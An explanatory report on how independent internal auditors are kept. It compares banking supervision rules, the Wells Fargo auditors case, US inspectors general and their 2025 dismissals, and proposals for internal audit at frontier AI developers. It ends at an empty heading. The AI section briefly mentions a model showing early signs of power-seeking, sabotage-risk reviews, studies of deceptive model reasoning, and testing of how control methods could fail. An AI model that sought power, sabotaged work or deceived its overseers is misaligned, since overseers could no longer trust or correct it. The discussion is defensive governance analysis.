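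The Basel Committee also warns boards not to conclude that internal audit works well just because the supervisor has found nothing wrong. This is sensible, since a supervisor who relied on the auditors' work may have missed the same problems that the auditors missed.

### Which rules bind whom

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards for banks. After the financial crisis, it issued 20 principles on internal audit to replace a paper from 2001 (Basel Committee, 2012). It has now restated them in the draft *Basel Consolidated Guidelines*, published in February 2026 with comments due by 26 June (Basel Committee, 2026). The principles have modest legal force because they are guidelines. According to the draft, members have agreed to implement the Committee's standards fully, but guidelines only supplement those standards, and the Committee's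 programme for checking what countries have adopted does not cover them.

The Federal Reserve's SR 13-1 applies to bank holding companies, some state-chartered banks and the US operations of foreign banks, if they have more than $10 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve revised it in October 2025, and the only change it lists is the removal of references to reputational risk.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the US Treasury, supervises national banks. Its "heightened standards" for large banks date from 2014 and appear in Appendix D to Part 30 of its regulations. They are guidelines, but the OCC issued them under a statute that lets it demand a compliance plan from a bank that falls short. They apply mainly to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, a threshold the OCC wants to raise sharply.

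The European Banking Authority (EBA) writes guidelines on internal governance for banks in the European Union, and national supervisors must follow them or explain why they don't. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) keeps internal audit as the third line and updates the text for a new banking directive. The draft would require a written statement of duties for every key function holder, including the head of internal audit. She could cite that statement if an executive later tried to make her responsible for the compliance programme.

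In the UK, the head of internal audit at a bank has been a regulated role under the Senior Managers Regime since 2016. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, must approve the person in advance. This protection may narrow, because the Treasury consulted in 2025 on requiring advance approval for fewer senior roles. The bank must also make a named director, normally a nonexecutive, personally responsible for protecting internal audit's independence.

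The Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* is a professional code for the UK and Ireland, published in September 2024 and in force since January 2025. It replaced a 2013 code for financial services and a 2020 code for companies and charities (BDO, *New Internal Audit Code of Practice*), and it was not designed for the public sector. Regulators including the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority gave input, according to the Chartered IIA's *Launch of new Internal Audit Code to strengthen corporate governance*. Companies do not have to follow it, though the official guidance to the UK Corporate Governance Code now refers to the institute's code and to the global Standards (Chartered IIA, 2024).

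| Text | Primary and secondary reporting lines | Appointment, removal and pay | Separation from risk and compliance | Notice to the supervisor | Supervisor's access to the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | Board or audit committee; no secondary line specified | No approver named; pay set independently of the areas under audit | Auditors do not design or run controls, and they audit both functions | Prompt notice of a new head, and of a departure and its circumstances | Regular meetings, with or without management; reports on request |
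| Federal Reserve, SR 13-1 | Audit committee; preferably the chief executive | Audit committee approves hiring, evaluation and pay; removal not listed | Chief audit executive does not operate controls | None specified | Examiners review the auditors' work and tell their head whether the function is effective |
| OCC, Appendix D | Audit committee; the committee or the chief executive | Audit committee approves all three | Independent of business units and risk management | None specified | Through ordinary examinations |
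| EBA guidelines | Management body; no secondary line specified | Nonexecutive side must approve removal; pay not tied to results of the areas under audit | Internal audit not combined with another control function | At significant banks, prompt notice of a removal and the main reasons | Through supervisors' general powers |
| UK rules | No fixed lines; a named director protects independence | Regulator approves the appointment | Separate from the bank's other functions, where proportionate | Application before appointment; notice of departure | Head of internal audit has a personal duty to be open with regulators |
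| UK Code of Practice | Audit committee chair; chief executive | Audit committee appoints and removes; its chair recommends pay | Internal audit not part of risk, compliance or finance | None specified | An open and cooperative relationship with regulators |

### Who hires, pays and dismisses the chief audit executive

The two American texts keep the board's approval of the chief audit executive's pay, which the IIA dropped in 2024. At a bank under SR 13-1, a chief financial officer who disliked an audit of his department could not decide the chief audit executive's raise on his own, because the audit committee approves it. Strangely, the Federal Reserve doesn't mention the chief audit executive's removal, but the OCC covers it in Appendix D.

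The Federal Reserve is also stricter than the IIA about the administrative reporting line. The IIA only advises that this line run to the chief executive. Under SR 13-1, an audit committee that allows another arrangement should write down its reasons and the safeguards, and check at least once a year whether the chief audit executive is still impartial. About half of the financial firms in the Internal Audit Foundation's survey had another arrangement, though many of them may be too small for SR 13-1 to apply.

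The UK Code is stricter about internal audit's primary reporting line than its secondary one. NEDonBoard's *Audit, risk and internal control* describes the primary line as running to the chair of the audit committee and the secondary line to the chief executive. Naming the chair, and not just the committee, gives the chief audit executive one person to contact. According to BDO's *Internal Audit Code of Practice consultation*, the draft let companies and charities run the secondary, or administrative, line to another senior manager who protected internal audit's independence, if the committee chair agreed.

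The Basel Committee relies on informing the supervisor rather than naming who should approve the appointment or removal of the head of internal audit. The supervisor should learn promptly when the head leaves and in what circumstances, and should consider meeting the head to discuss the reasons.

A chief audit executive might resign "for family reasons" three weeks after a dispute over a finding on bad loans. The minutes might record only her resignation and the directors' thanks, but the supervisor may learn about the loans if it meets her alone. A chief executive who expects such a meeting also has a reason not to force her out. However, the supervisor only has to consider meeting her, and she may hold back because she has agreed to keep quiet or wants a good reference.

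Advance approval lets a UK regulator reject a candidate who knows too little about auditing or is too close to the chief executive. It gives much less protection to an auditor already in post, although a chief executive who removes a difficult auditor must find a successor the regulator will accept.

### Keeping auditors out of management's decisions

Banking supervisors are stricter than the IIA about a chief audit executive who also runs compliance or risk management. The EBA rules out combining internal audit with another control function, although it sometimes allows risk management and compliance to be combined. The Federal Reserve wants the chief audit executive to have no responsibility for operating the system of internal control.

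About a quarter of the financial firms in the Internal Audit Foundation's survey combined the audit and risk management jobs, so practice is looser than these texts suggest. Some of these firms are probably insurers or small lenders under different rules, but the figure is still high for an industry whose main supervisors object to combining them.

The Basel Committee adds a duty that depends on this separation. The head of internal audit should tell the board if senior managers and the risk team disagree significantly about how much risk the bank faces and the risk team hasn't reported the disagreement. For example, the risk team might estimate that a recession would cost the bank $400 million, while the chief executive insists on $150 million and only his figure appears in the board papers. The head of internal audit has to tell the directors about both figures, but doesn't have to work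 out which is right. This would be hard if she also ran the risk team, because she would have to report her own failure to inform the board.

Supervisors also expect auditors to challenge management firmly. Under SR 13-1, internal audit may recommend that the bank restrict a line of business until that line has working controls. After a fraud or a large loss, auditors should make sure that managers review what went wrong, and should then evaluate the managers' explanation. In some cases, auditors should do their own review.

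The UK Code gives chief internal auditors the right to attend meetings of the executive committee, the group of top managers who run the company. They would then hear about a new product months before its launch. Regular attendance could make them feel responsible for the committee's decisions, so they should attend as non-voting observers.

### Auditors who talk to the supervisor

A bank's chief audit executive who loses an argument with the board can take it to the supervisor, while her counterparts at most private companies have nobody else to tell. The Basel Committee wants supervisors to meet internal auditors periodically to discuss the auditors' findings, their plan and the risks they see. The supervisor decides case by case whether senior managers may attend, and it can ask for the audit reports.

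UK law goes further by making disclosure a personal duty. An approved head of internal audit must tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to be told. If the chief executive tells her to keep a serious finding inside the bank, she can refuse on the grounds that complying might end her career.

One drawback of this access is that a branch manager may tell an auditor less if he thinks the government will hear whatever he says, and internal audit depends heavily on people volunteering what they know. The Basel Committee asks supervisors and internal auditors to make sure that their contacts do not undermine each other's independence, but it does not explain how. It is hard to say how much candour is lost. Bank managers already expect examiners to read much of what they write, so the extra loss is probably smaller than it would be in an industry with no tradition of supervision.

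### What happened to Wells Fargo's auditors

For years, Wells Fargo employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In January 2020, the OCC brought charges against several former executives, including David Julian, the bank's chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, an executive audit director. After a hearing, an administrative law judge found against both auditors in 2022, and the OCC issued its *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) on 14 January 2025.

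According to Banking Dive, the OCC concluded that Julian had failed to plan and manage audit work that would detect and document the misconduct, and had failed to escalate it adequately. The OCC fined him $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million, and ordered both to cease and desist from unsafe practices. The judge had recommended banning Julian from the industry, but the OCC did not do so.

Both men appealed. Three months later, under new leadership, the OCC (2025) settled with Julian for $100,000 and with McLinko for $50,000, and kept personal cease and desist orders against them. Together they paid less than 2% of the original fines. Neither admitted wrongdoing, according to Texas Ally's *$18.5M in fines imposed on former Wells Fargo execs prove elusive*. The settlements ended the appeal, so the court never ruled on the OCC's findings.

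Julian disputes that he was part of the problem. In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he said the bank kept him on paid leave for about a year because its leaders saw him as part of the solution. He also said that a statement he made in 2018 had "the benefit of hindsight". He has a point, because a pattern of fake accounts looks much more obvious after the scandal than in one year's audit plan.

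The OCC's case against the auditors was about work they did not plan and warnings they did not pass on. A reporting line to the audit committee does not help if a subject never gets into the audit plan. Supervision did not make up for this either. The OCC had examiners at the bank throughout this period and conceded in a 2017 review that it had been slow to act. The case shows that a supervisor can pursue auditors personally for weak auditing, whereas a professional body can do no more than expel a member. It is unclear whether the threat of such action deters auditors after those settlements.

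### The American rules are getting narrower

In December 2025 the OCC proposed to raise the threshold for its heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion in assets, which it estimated would reduce the number of covered banks from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). It could still apply the standards to a smaller bank with highly complex or risky operations, but expects to do so only in extraordinary circumstances. It also asked whether to change internal audit's responsibilities and whether to rescind the standards altogether.

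The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) listed no final version of this proposal by 13 November 2026, so the $50 billion threshold apparently still applies. If the OCC adopts the change, Appendix D would no longer apply to a national bank with $300 billion in assets. The bank would still have to meet the OCC's basic safety and soundness standards, and its holding company would still be subject to SR 13-1.

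A rule the OCC has already finalized may matter more. On 27 August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, limited when their examiners may issue a "matter requiring attention", the usual formal criticism of a bank. Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* explains that examiners generally need an actual violation of a banking law or regulation, or an imprudent act that has materially harmed the bank's finances or could do so. A threat to the deposit insurance fund also counts.

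Suppose a bank's chief audit executive reports to the head of lending and has never met the audit committee alone. An examiner could once have criticised this as poor governance, but would now probably have to connect it to a violation or to a plausible and material loss. That is difficult because independent auditors are meant to find problems before they cause losses.

The agencies argue that examiners had spent too much time on policies and paperwork and too little on financial risks. That is a reasonable criticism of some supervision, and the Wells Fargo case reflects poorly on the older approach. But examiners can check reporting lines with little effort, and doing so helps them judge how far to trust the bank's numbers.

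The new rule does not apply to actions against individuals, according to Mondaq's *OCC And FDIC Overhaul Bank Supervision, MRAs, And Enforcement Framework* (2026). The OCC could therefore still bring a case like the one against Julian, even where it would struggle to criticise the bank for the same weakness.

### Which of these a board could adopt by itself

Most of the additions need no supervisor. Any audit committee could put these in the internal audit charter:

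- approval of the chief audit executive's appointment, removal, evaluation and pay
- a written reason, reviewed every year, if she reports administratively to anyone but the chief executive
- a ban on her running risk management or compliance
- her right to attend executive committee meetings
- her duty to tell the board when managers and the risk team seriously disagree

A committee could also ask for the regular reporting that the Federal Reserve expects at banks, including changes to the audit plan (with reasons for the significant ones), significant changes in audit staffing, overdue findings, and a comparison of budgeted with actual audit hours. The committee would then learn of a hiring freeze or a cancelled audit within a few months.

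Under the UK Code, the Chartered IIA wants the annual report to summarise what internal audit did and give a conclusion on its impact. This tells outsiders less than a published external assessment would, but they get it every year.

Other protections depend on someone with power over the board, such as a regulator who can veto a bad appointment, order a remediation plan or fine a director. A company can't create such a regulator for itself. It can hire an outside adviser to do some of this, but the board can dismiss the adviser. Similarly, a board could let its chief audit executive speak freely to an outside body, then withdraw the permission when she first needed it.

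The exit interview is somewhere in between. The audit committee's chair could promise to meet every departing chief audit executive alone, and the company could promise to announce the departure within, say, ten days. An auditor who left because of the chief executive might well tell the chair so. If she left because the committee had ignored her, she would have little reason to expect the chair to listen this time, and meeting a supervisor would be more useful.

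## How do inspectors general answer to both an agency head and Congress?

Inspectors general lead the offices that audit and investigate United States federal agencies. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, they report to both the head of their agency and Congress, and anyone can read much of what they write. A bank's chief audit executive can also take a dispute to an outside body, the bank's supervisor, but most of what she tells it stays private.

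In January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice required by the Inspector General Act. Eight sued, but by July 2026 no court had given them a remedy, so the requirement had not protected them from a president who ignored it.

### Two superiors

The Act, as published on GovInfo, puts each inspector general under the "general supervision" of the agency head, who may delegate it only to the next in rank. Neither official may prevent the inspector general from starting, carrying out or completing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena. The secretary of agriculture can therefore complain about an audit of crop insurance but can't cancel it, and the official who runs crop insurance has no authority over the inspector general. At a few departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, the head may block an audit on listed grounds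 such as national security, but Congress then receives an explanation.

Inspectors general also have a legal right to their agency's records. Justice Department lawyers argued for years that other laws, such as those on wiretaps, could override this right. Congress amended the Act in 2016 so that other laws limit this access only if they expressly refer to inspectors general. Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from contractors, which no corporate auditor can do.

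Each inspector general writes a report twice a year on the problems the office has found and the recommendations the agency hasn't carried out. The agency head has 30 days to send the report to Congress and may attach comments. Inspectors general also publish most of their individual audits.

For "particularly serious or flagrant" problems, the Act provides a faster route, known as the seven-day letter. Suppose an inspector learns that her department has been paying disaster grants to a company that doesn't exist, and that a senior official ignored two warnings. She writes to the secretary immediately, and he must send her letter to the relevant committees of Congress within seven days. He can use the week to stop the payments and write a reply. Much of the letter's value probably comes from the threat of sending it, which gives the secretary a good reason to fix the problem first. Its weakness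 is that it reaches Congress through the secretary, though the inspector can also call the committees herself.

The Act also lets Congress see how much funding each inspector general requested, though Congress can still provide less. Since 2008, the president's budget has had to show each inspector general's request beside the amount the president proposes. Inspectors general may add comments if the president's proposal would substantially inhibit their work.

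Finally, inspectors general review one another. Every three years, another inspector general's office examines how each office does its audits, and the results appear in the twice-yearly reports. The Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency, to which they all belong, organises these reviews. Unlike commercial assessors, the reviewers don't have to compete for the next contract, but they know that a colleague will review them in turn.

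| Subject | Chief audit executive under the Standards | Inspector general appointed by the president |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Board authorises | President nominates and Senate confirms |
| Removal | Board authorises | President decides, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and reasons |
| Attempts to stop an audit | Impairment, which she reports to the board | Unlawful, with narrow exceptions |
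| Budget | Board approves | Congress decides, after seeing the inspector's own request |
| Serious problems | She escalates them to the board | Agency head sends her letter to Congress within seven days |
| Readers of the results | Board and management | Agency head, Congress and usually the public |
| Outside review | At least every five years, with results to the board | Every three years, with published results |

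An inspector general has a stronger position than a chief audit executive on almost everything except dismissal. A chief executive needs the board's agreement to remove the chief audit executive, whereas removing an inspector general requires only notice to Congress.

### How the notice rule developed

According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the rule for removing inspectors general falls between removal without limits and removal only for cause. A president can dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason but must tell Congress why.

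Ronald Reagan removed the inspectors general he inherited when he took office in 1981. Congress could object but could not reverse the removals. At a hearing that April, the chair of a House subcommittee said his concerns had eased, partly because the administration had renominated five of the removed inspectors general, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020).

In 2008 Congress began to require 30 days' notice before an inspector general is removed. President Trump gave this notice when he removed permanent inspectors general in 2020. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*, the only reason he offered was that he no longer had confidence in them. Congress responded in 2022 by requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

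The 2022 amendments also restrict putting an inspector general on leave. Previously, a president could do this on the same day as sending Congress the removal notice, defeating the purpose of the 30-day wait. The president must now usually give Congress 15 days' notice before putting an inspector on leave (Congressional Research Service, 2024). During the 30 days before a removal, the president can't put the inspector on leave without a specific finding about the threat the inspector poses. When a post falls vacant, the inspector's first assistant takes over. The president may choose someone else, but only from an inspector general's office and after another 30 days' notice.

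The same notice rule covers inspectors general whom agency heads appoint, mostly at smaller agencies. If a board or commission runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must also agree to remove the inspector general.

### The dismissals of January 2025

On 24 January 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, the White House sent identical two-sentence emails to 17 inspectors general. The emails attributed their removal to "changing priorities", according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. All but two of the inspectors general at cabinet agencies lost their jobs. The agency heads then cut off the dismissed officials' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*.

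The eight who sued in February included the inspectors general of the Defense, State and Veterans Affairs departments. They asked the court to declare their removals ineffective, order the government to stop obstructing them and award back pay.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled on 24 September 2025, eight months after the emails. She called it "obvious" that the president had violated the Act, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, but refused to reinstate anyone. The inspectors had to show irreparable harm to get an injunction, and she held that their "inability to perform their duties for 30 days is not irreparable harm", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, the president could have sent Congress a proper notice and dismissed them again a month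 later.

The Act's weak protection also led to a weak remedy. Under the Act, inspectors general were entitled to only 30 more days in office, so the judge could restore no more than that. If the president could remove them only for misconduct, an unlawful dismissal might deprive them of years in office.

She paused the rest of the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned members of the Federal Trade Commission. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not restrict the president to removing them "for cause". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that the Court left open whether the president can directly remove officials whom agency heads appoint. A rule that requires notice but allows removal for any reason might survive this decision, but Congress will find it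 much harder to replace the notice rule with a stronger one.

The inspectors' case then resumed, and on 20 July 2026 Judge Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment motions, with a conference in the week of 24 August. The dispute is now mainly about legal remedies such as back pay. Even if the inspectors win all of these remedies, they will have missed months in which they might have audited the new administration.

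A dismissed federal prosecutor got a better result in October 2026, when another judge reinstated her retroactively and awarded her back pay up to the date she took a new job, according to CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules*. Her claim rested on civil service law, which protects a career employee's job rather than just a month's notice, so her case is an uncertain guide to what the inspectors general will get.

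### Pressure through money

A president can weaken inspectors general without dismissing any. The White House's budget proposal for fiscal 2027 would cut 85 full-time employees and nearly $22 million from the inspector general's office at Homeland Security, according to FedScoop's *White House wants to downsize DHS inspector general office*. The department's overall budget authority would rise 5.7%, to $118.4 billion. The budget documents acknowledge that the staff cuts would affect the office's capacity for oversight and its ability to do audits that Congress requests.

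The separate budget line worked as intended here, because everyone could see the size of the cut and its likely effect before Congress decided. It is less useful against a hold on money, which, like a corporate hiring freeze, doesn't show up in the approved budget. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the administration put such a hold on the inspectors' council's money in 2025.

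The council may not survive in any case. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the council committee that investigates complaints against inspectors general. It found that investigations routinely overran a 150-day legal deadline and that some final reports did not accurately reflect what the investigators had concluded, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Sessions, Higgins, Biggs Continue Oversight of CIGIE*, a press release from Republicans who had asked for the review.

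Supporters of a House bill to abolish the council cited these findings when the bill appeared in July 2026 (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). The bill, which would also let the White House oversee inspectors general, passed the House Oversight Committee that September, according to *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026) by American Oversight, an advocacy group that opposes the bill. Several former leaders of the council have proposed reforming it instead (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*).

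The criticism of the council seems fair, since inspectors who investigate their colleagues have a conflict of interest. But the bill would replace that conflict with a larger one. It would be like a company moving oversight of internal audit from the audit committee to the chief executive's office because the committee had been slow.

### What happens to the work

It is hard to tell how much the dismissals have changed what inspectors' offices produce. FedScoop reports that these offices have lost nearly 1,500 staff since 2024, more than 110 of them at Homeland Security. By April 2026 the Homeland Security office had also failed to post two consecutive twice-yearly reports, though the post of inspector general wasn't vacant and the same person had held it for nearly six years. FedScoop points to lapses in the department's funding and suggests that the secretary's sign-off may have added to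 the delay. If so, a secretary can delay a report even though the law requires him or her to pass it on to Congress.

Acting inspectors general might do harm that a count of reports would miss. An office that publishes 60 audits a year might still publish 60 under an acting head, but with more on travel claims and fewer on contracts the secretary favours. An acting head who hopes for the permanent job has a reason to make that change, much like a corporate auditor who hopes to join management. To detect it, someone would have to compare the subjects and findings of audits before and after the vacancy, and allow for staff cuts and a change of administration.

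Filling the posts doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In The Daily Beast's *Trump Is Turning Government Watchdogs Into MAGA Lapdogs*, a former Interior Department inspector general argues that two new appointees are helping to run policy. One, at the Labor Department, joined the acting secretary in demanding that financial institutions freeze nearly $1 billion linked to unemployment insurance fraud. The former inspector general has an interest in the matter, since he was among those Trump dismissed, but his point about the role is sound. An inspector general who helps order a freeze has the same conflict as a chief audit executive who runs compliance.

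### Is a notice rule worth having?

Defenders of the model can point to 1981, when protest helped bring some inspectors back, and to 2020, when the president at least gave notice. They can also argue that someone must be able to remove an inspector general who is lazy, partisan or abusive, and the council's record suggests that other inspectors won't act quickly. Even in 2025, the rule gave the judge a clear standard to apply, and the dismissed Interior inspector general told Government Executive (2025) that the judge's recognition of the violation "matters".

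That recognition came eight months late and changed nothing at the agencies. Notice is useful because it gives others time to act, and the president gave none. The Senate could still have refused to confirm successors, but by June 2025 nominees for two of the plaintiffs' posts, at Veterans Affairs and Labor, were already advancing. The Veterans Affairs nominee, Cheryl Mason, has since become chair of the inspectors' council.

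The objection is therefore persuasive against notice as the main protection, but much less so against a second reporting line. Outsiders can still learn a good deal from public budgets and published audits, even when Congress does little with them. The missing protection was a requirement that the president get another body's consent before removing an inspector. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Authority to Limit the Removal of Inspectors General* describes restricting the removal power as perhaps the most direct way to make inspectors general more independent. After *Slaughter*, Congress may no longer be able to do that.

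### What a company could copy

A company doesn't have this constitutional problem. Its board can agree to limit its own power over the chief audit executive, and her employment contract can require the company to pay her if the board breaks that agreement.

Suppose she earns $360,000 a year. If the contract promises only 30 days' notice, ignoring it costs the company about $30,000, which a determined chief executive would willingly pay. The contract could instead promise two years' salary, or $720,000, if the company dismisses her without notice, written reasons and a two-thirds vote of the board. It should also preserve her access to records during the notice period, and the payment should not depend on her silence.

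The reasons for the dismissal should also go to a second body outside management and the board. At some AI developers, this could be a trust or a nonprofit. Each year, the same body could receive internal audit's requested budget, approved budget and actual spending, so that it would notice if the budget was cut or approved money was withheld. The company could also require that body's consent before cutting the audit budget by more than, say, 10% in a year.

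The seven-day letter is easy to copy and could be improved. The chief audit executive would send a serious finding to the chief executive, who would have seven days to forward it to the second body with comments. If the chief executive didn't forward it, the chief audit executive would send it herself on the eighth day. Seven days may be too long at an AI developer. If she learns on a Monday that staff skipped a required safety test, and the model comes out on Thursday, the second body needs her letter by Tuesday.

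The value of these promises depends on who can enforce them. If they appear only in the internal audit charter, the board can delete them at its next meeting. A contract with the second body is harder to escape because the board can't amend it alone, but that body must be willing to sue to enforce it.

Other protections need a statute. A company can't oblige a government agency to read its auditor's reports, make it an offence to obstruct her, or give her the power to subpoena a supplier. It can promise not to sue her for disclosing confidential information, but it can't stop its business partners from suing. Any such statute should specify what happens if the company breaks it. For example, it could provide that a dismissal has no effect until the second body has received the notice and the 30 days have passed, and that the auditor keeps full pay and access to records in the meantime. She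 could then ask a court to enforce a definite right, without having to prove that losing a month in the job had done her irreparable harm.

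## What rules and commitments on internal audit apply to AI developers?

California and New York have passed AI safety laws that let companies decide how to handle internal audit. The European Commission accepts an internal audit function as one way to keep a commitment in its code of practice. In September 2026, six companies promised the White House to have a team that resembles an internal audit function. The New York Stock Exchange has the firmest requirement, which it wrote long before frontier AI developers existed.

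### The case for internal audit

Schuett first considers the tests that developers run on their own models for dangerous capabilities. The people who run these tests often built the model and want to release it, so they may play down a worrying result without meaning to. They may also miss a capability, or rely on a laboratory test that predicts little about how people will use the model. Schuett suggests that internal auditors examine how the company chooses its tests, find out what other developers test for, and challenge biased interpretations of the results. The auditors would have to leave the final interpretation to others to stay independent.

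Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all committed the companies to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could sit in on meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether the company had followed the framework in substance or only gone through the formalities.

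Internal audit would also benefit the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and some of them then had to resign. Schuett admits that it is hard to know what internal audit would have changed, but the directors would at least have had a second source of information.

Schuett also proposes that internal audit serve as a contact for whistleblowers, which is a less usual role. Suppose an engineer thinks a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the head of research threatens to fire him if he speaks up. He could go to internal audit, which could tell the board without sensitive details leaving the company. He will do this only if he trusts the auditors not to tell the head of research, so the proposal depends on a real reporting line to the board.

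### Delays, capture and a shortage of auditors

Schuett concedes that internal audit would slow developers down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its risk assessment, which might have added weeks or months. He replies that rushed releases are also expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example is not ideal, since internal auditors examine controls and might easily have missed a wrong answer in a demonstration. A better reply is that internal audit can only report a problem to the board, which may still decide to go ahead with the release.

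Schuett also concedes a more serious problem, which is that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors. Schuett recommends complementing internal audit with outside auditors, independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards. These help, but outsiders also depend on the company for access and often for their fees.

Finally, few people understand both AI and internal auditing. Schuett would train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. If the specialists come from the company's own safety team, they will need to wait at least a year before auditing their former work.

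Schuett still does not think developers are better off without internal audit. He also doubts that they should be free to choose whether to have it, and expects that regulation will eventually be necessary and may require it.

### Employees or outsiders?

Schuett left open how a developer would set up internal audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of staffing it.

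| Who does the audits | Main advantage | Main risk to independence | Exposure of sensitive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | They know the company and can follow up on problems | Outsiders may think the company is marking its own work, and auditors may have designed the controls they review | Lowest |
| Employees and outside specialists together | Inside knowledge combined with outside expertise | Nobody may be clearly responsible for a finding | Moderate, because employees can handle the most sensitive material |
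| An outside firm | Quick to set up, with established methods | The firm may also want to sell the company consulting or software | Highest |

For audits by employees, they supplement the familiar safeguards with one specific to AI developers, which is that auditors' pay should not depend on releasing models. They concede that even a team with these safeguards may not convince outsiders. An outside firm looks more independent but may know too little about the company to tell whether a control works in practice.

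Gomez and colleagues consider the mixed arrangement, where an in-house chief audit executive brings in specialists, to be the most flexible. A company can also switch between arrangements. Monzo, a British online bank, contracted out all of its internal audit in 2018, later moved to a mixed arrangement, and did most of the work itself by 2024.

Their example of outside involvement is METR, an AI evaluation research organisation, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not itself inspect most of the sensitive evidence. This protects secrets, but it makes the review depend heavily on the insider who supplies the answers. The outside specialists are not much more independent than the chief audit executive if she decides what they see and another executive decides what she sees.

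### How much should auditors see?

Under the Standards, internal auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. At a frontier AI developer, this could include a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have the model, so Gomez and colleagues match access to the type of audit. Auditors can review the board's oversight with little more than documents and interviews. They need logs and system settings to find out whether security controls work, and they need test results and sometimes the model itself to check the model's behaviour.

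Developers can give auditors limited access to their most sensitive material. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, access to the internal reasoning of two models for a fixed period and at a limited rate. Developers could also use secure rooms and monitor what auditors do there. If a developer still refuses access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to state that they can give only limited assurance.

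A manager who dislikes an audit could also use security as an excuse to refuse access. The board can make this harder by approving the access rules before any dispute arises and by requiring anyone who refuses a request to give the board written reasons.

Audits are also harder to schedule than at most companies. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so a developer that audited its release process once a year might release three models between audits. They suggest keeping annual audits for things that change slowly, such as the board's oversight, and adding reviews of six to eight weeks when a new risk appears. Automated checks could run continuously. Their main objection to auditing everything quarterly is that more frequent audits take up more of the safety team's time. An audit plan that changes often also gives managers more chances to get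 a topic removed, so the audit committee should approve removals as well as additions.

Little is publicly known about developers' internal audit practices. Schuett found no sign that any developer had an internal audit function, but noted that a company might have one without announcing it. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was giving assurance on developers' governance or on whether developers followed their own safety frameworks.

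### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places special obligations on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. These companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in 2025. Within the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers severe, large-scale risks, which the Act calls systemic risks. The chapter was written on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

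In Commitment 8, companies promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk at each level of the organisation. One responsibility is assurance: someone must tell the board in its supervisory role, or another suitable independent body, whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The Commission lists "internal assurance providers (e.g. an internal audit function)" among those who may share this work, but only "if available", so the general rule does not oblige a company to create an internal audit function.

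The Commission will presume that an arrangement is sufficient if the company gives responsibility for assurance to a suitable party, such as "a Chief Audit Executive, a Head of Internal Audit, or a relevant sub-committee", and that party is supported by an "internal audit function, or equivalent" and outside assurance as appropriate. The code names the chief audit executive as an example, which the AI Act does not.

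The words "or equivalent" are broad. Anthropic, for instance, has had a team whose job is to show how its methods for controlling models could fail. A company might call such a team equivalent to internal audit, and the team's tests could well be better than an auditor's. But the commitment requires someone to report to the board or a similar body on whether the company's risk processes are adequate. A team that tests models and reports to the head of research would not assess those processes or report on them to such a body.

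The code's reporting line is therefore weak. Assurance must reach people who supervise management, but the Commission does not specify who appoints, pays or dismisses the person who gives it. The executive who monitors systemic risk must not also run research or product development, but the same list contains no such rule for the head of assurance. A company could apparently make one person responsible for both monitoring and assurance, which the IIA would allow only with safeguards.

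Small companies can do less. Their boards may assess the risk processes from time to time, for example when approving a review of the safety framework. This is reasonable for most small businesses, but a company with few employees can still build a dangerous model.

One provision improves on the Standards. It requires the board to oversee the resources of everyone responsible for systemic risk, and the Commission counts computing power as a resource, along with staff and money. An auditor may need many hours on expensive chips to repeat a safety test, so a head of research who controls the chips could prevent the audit even if the audit budget stayed the same.

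### California and New York

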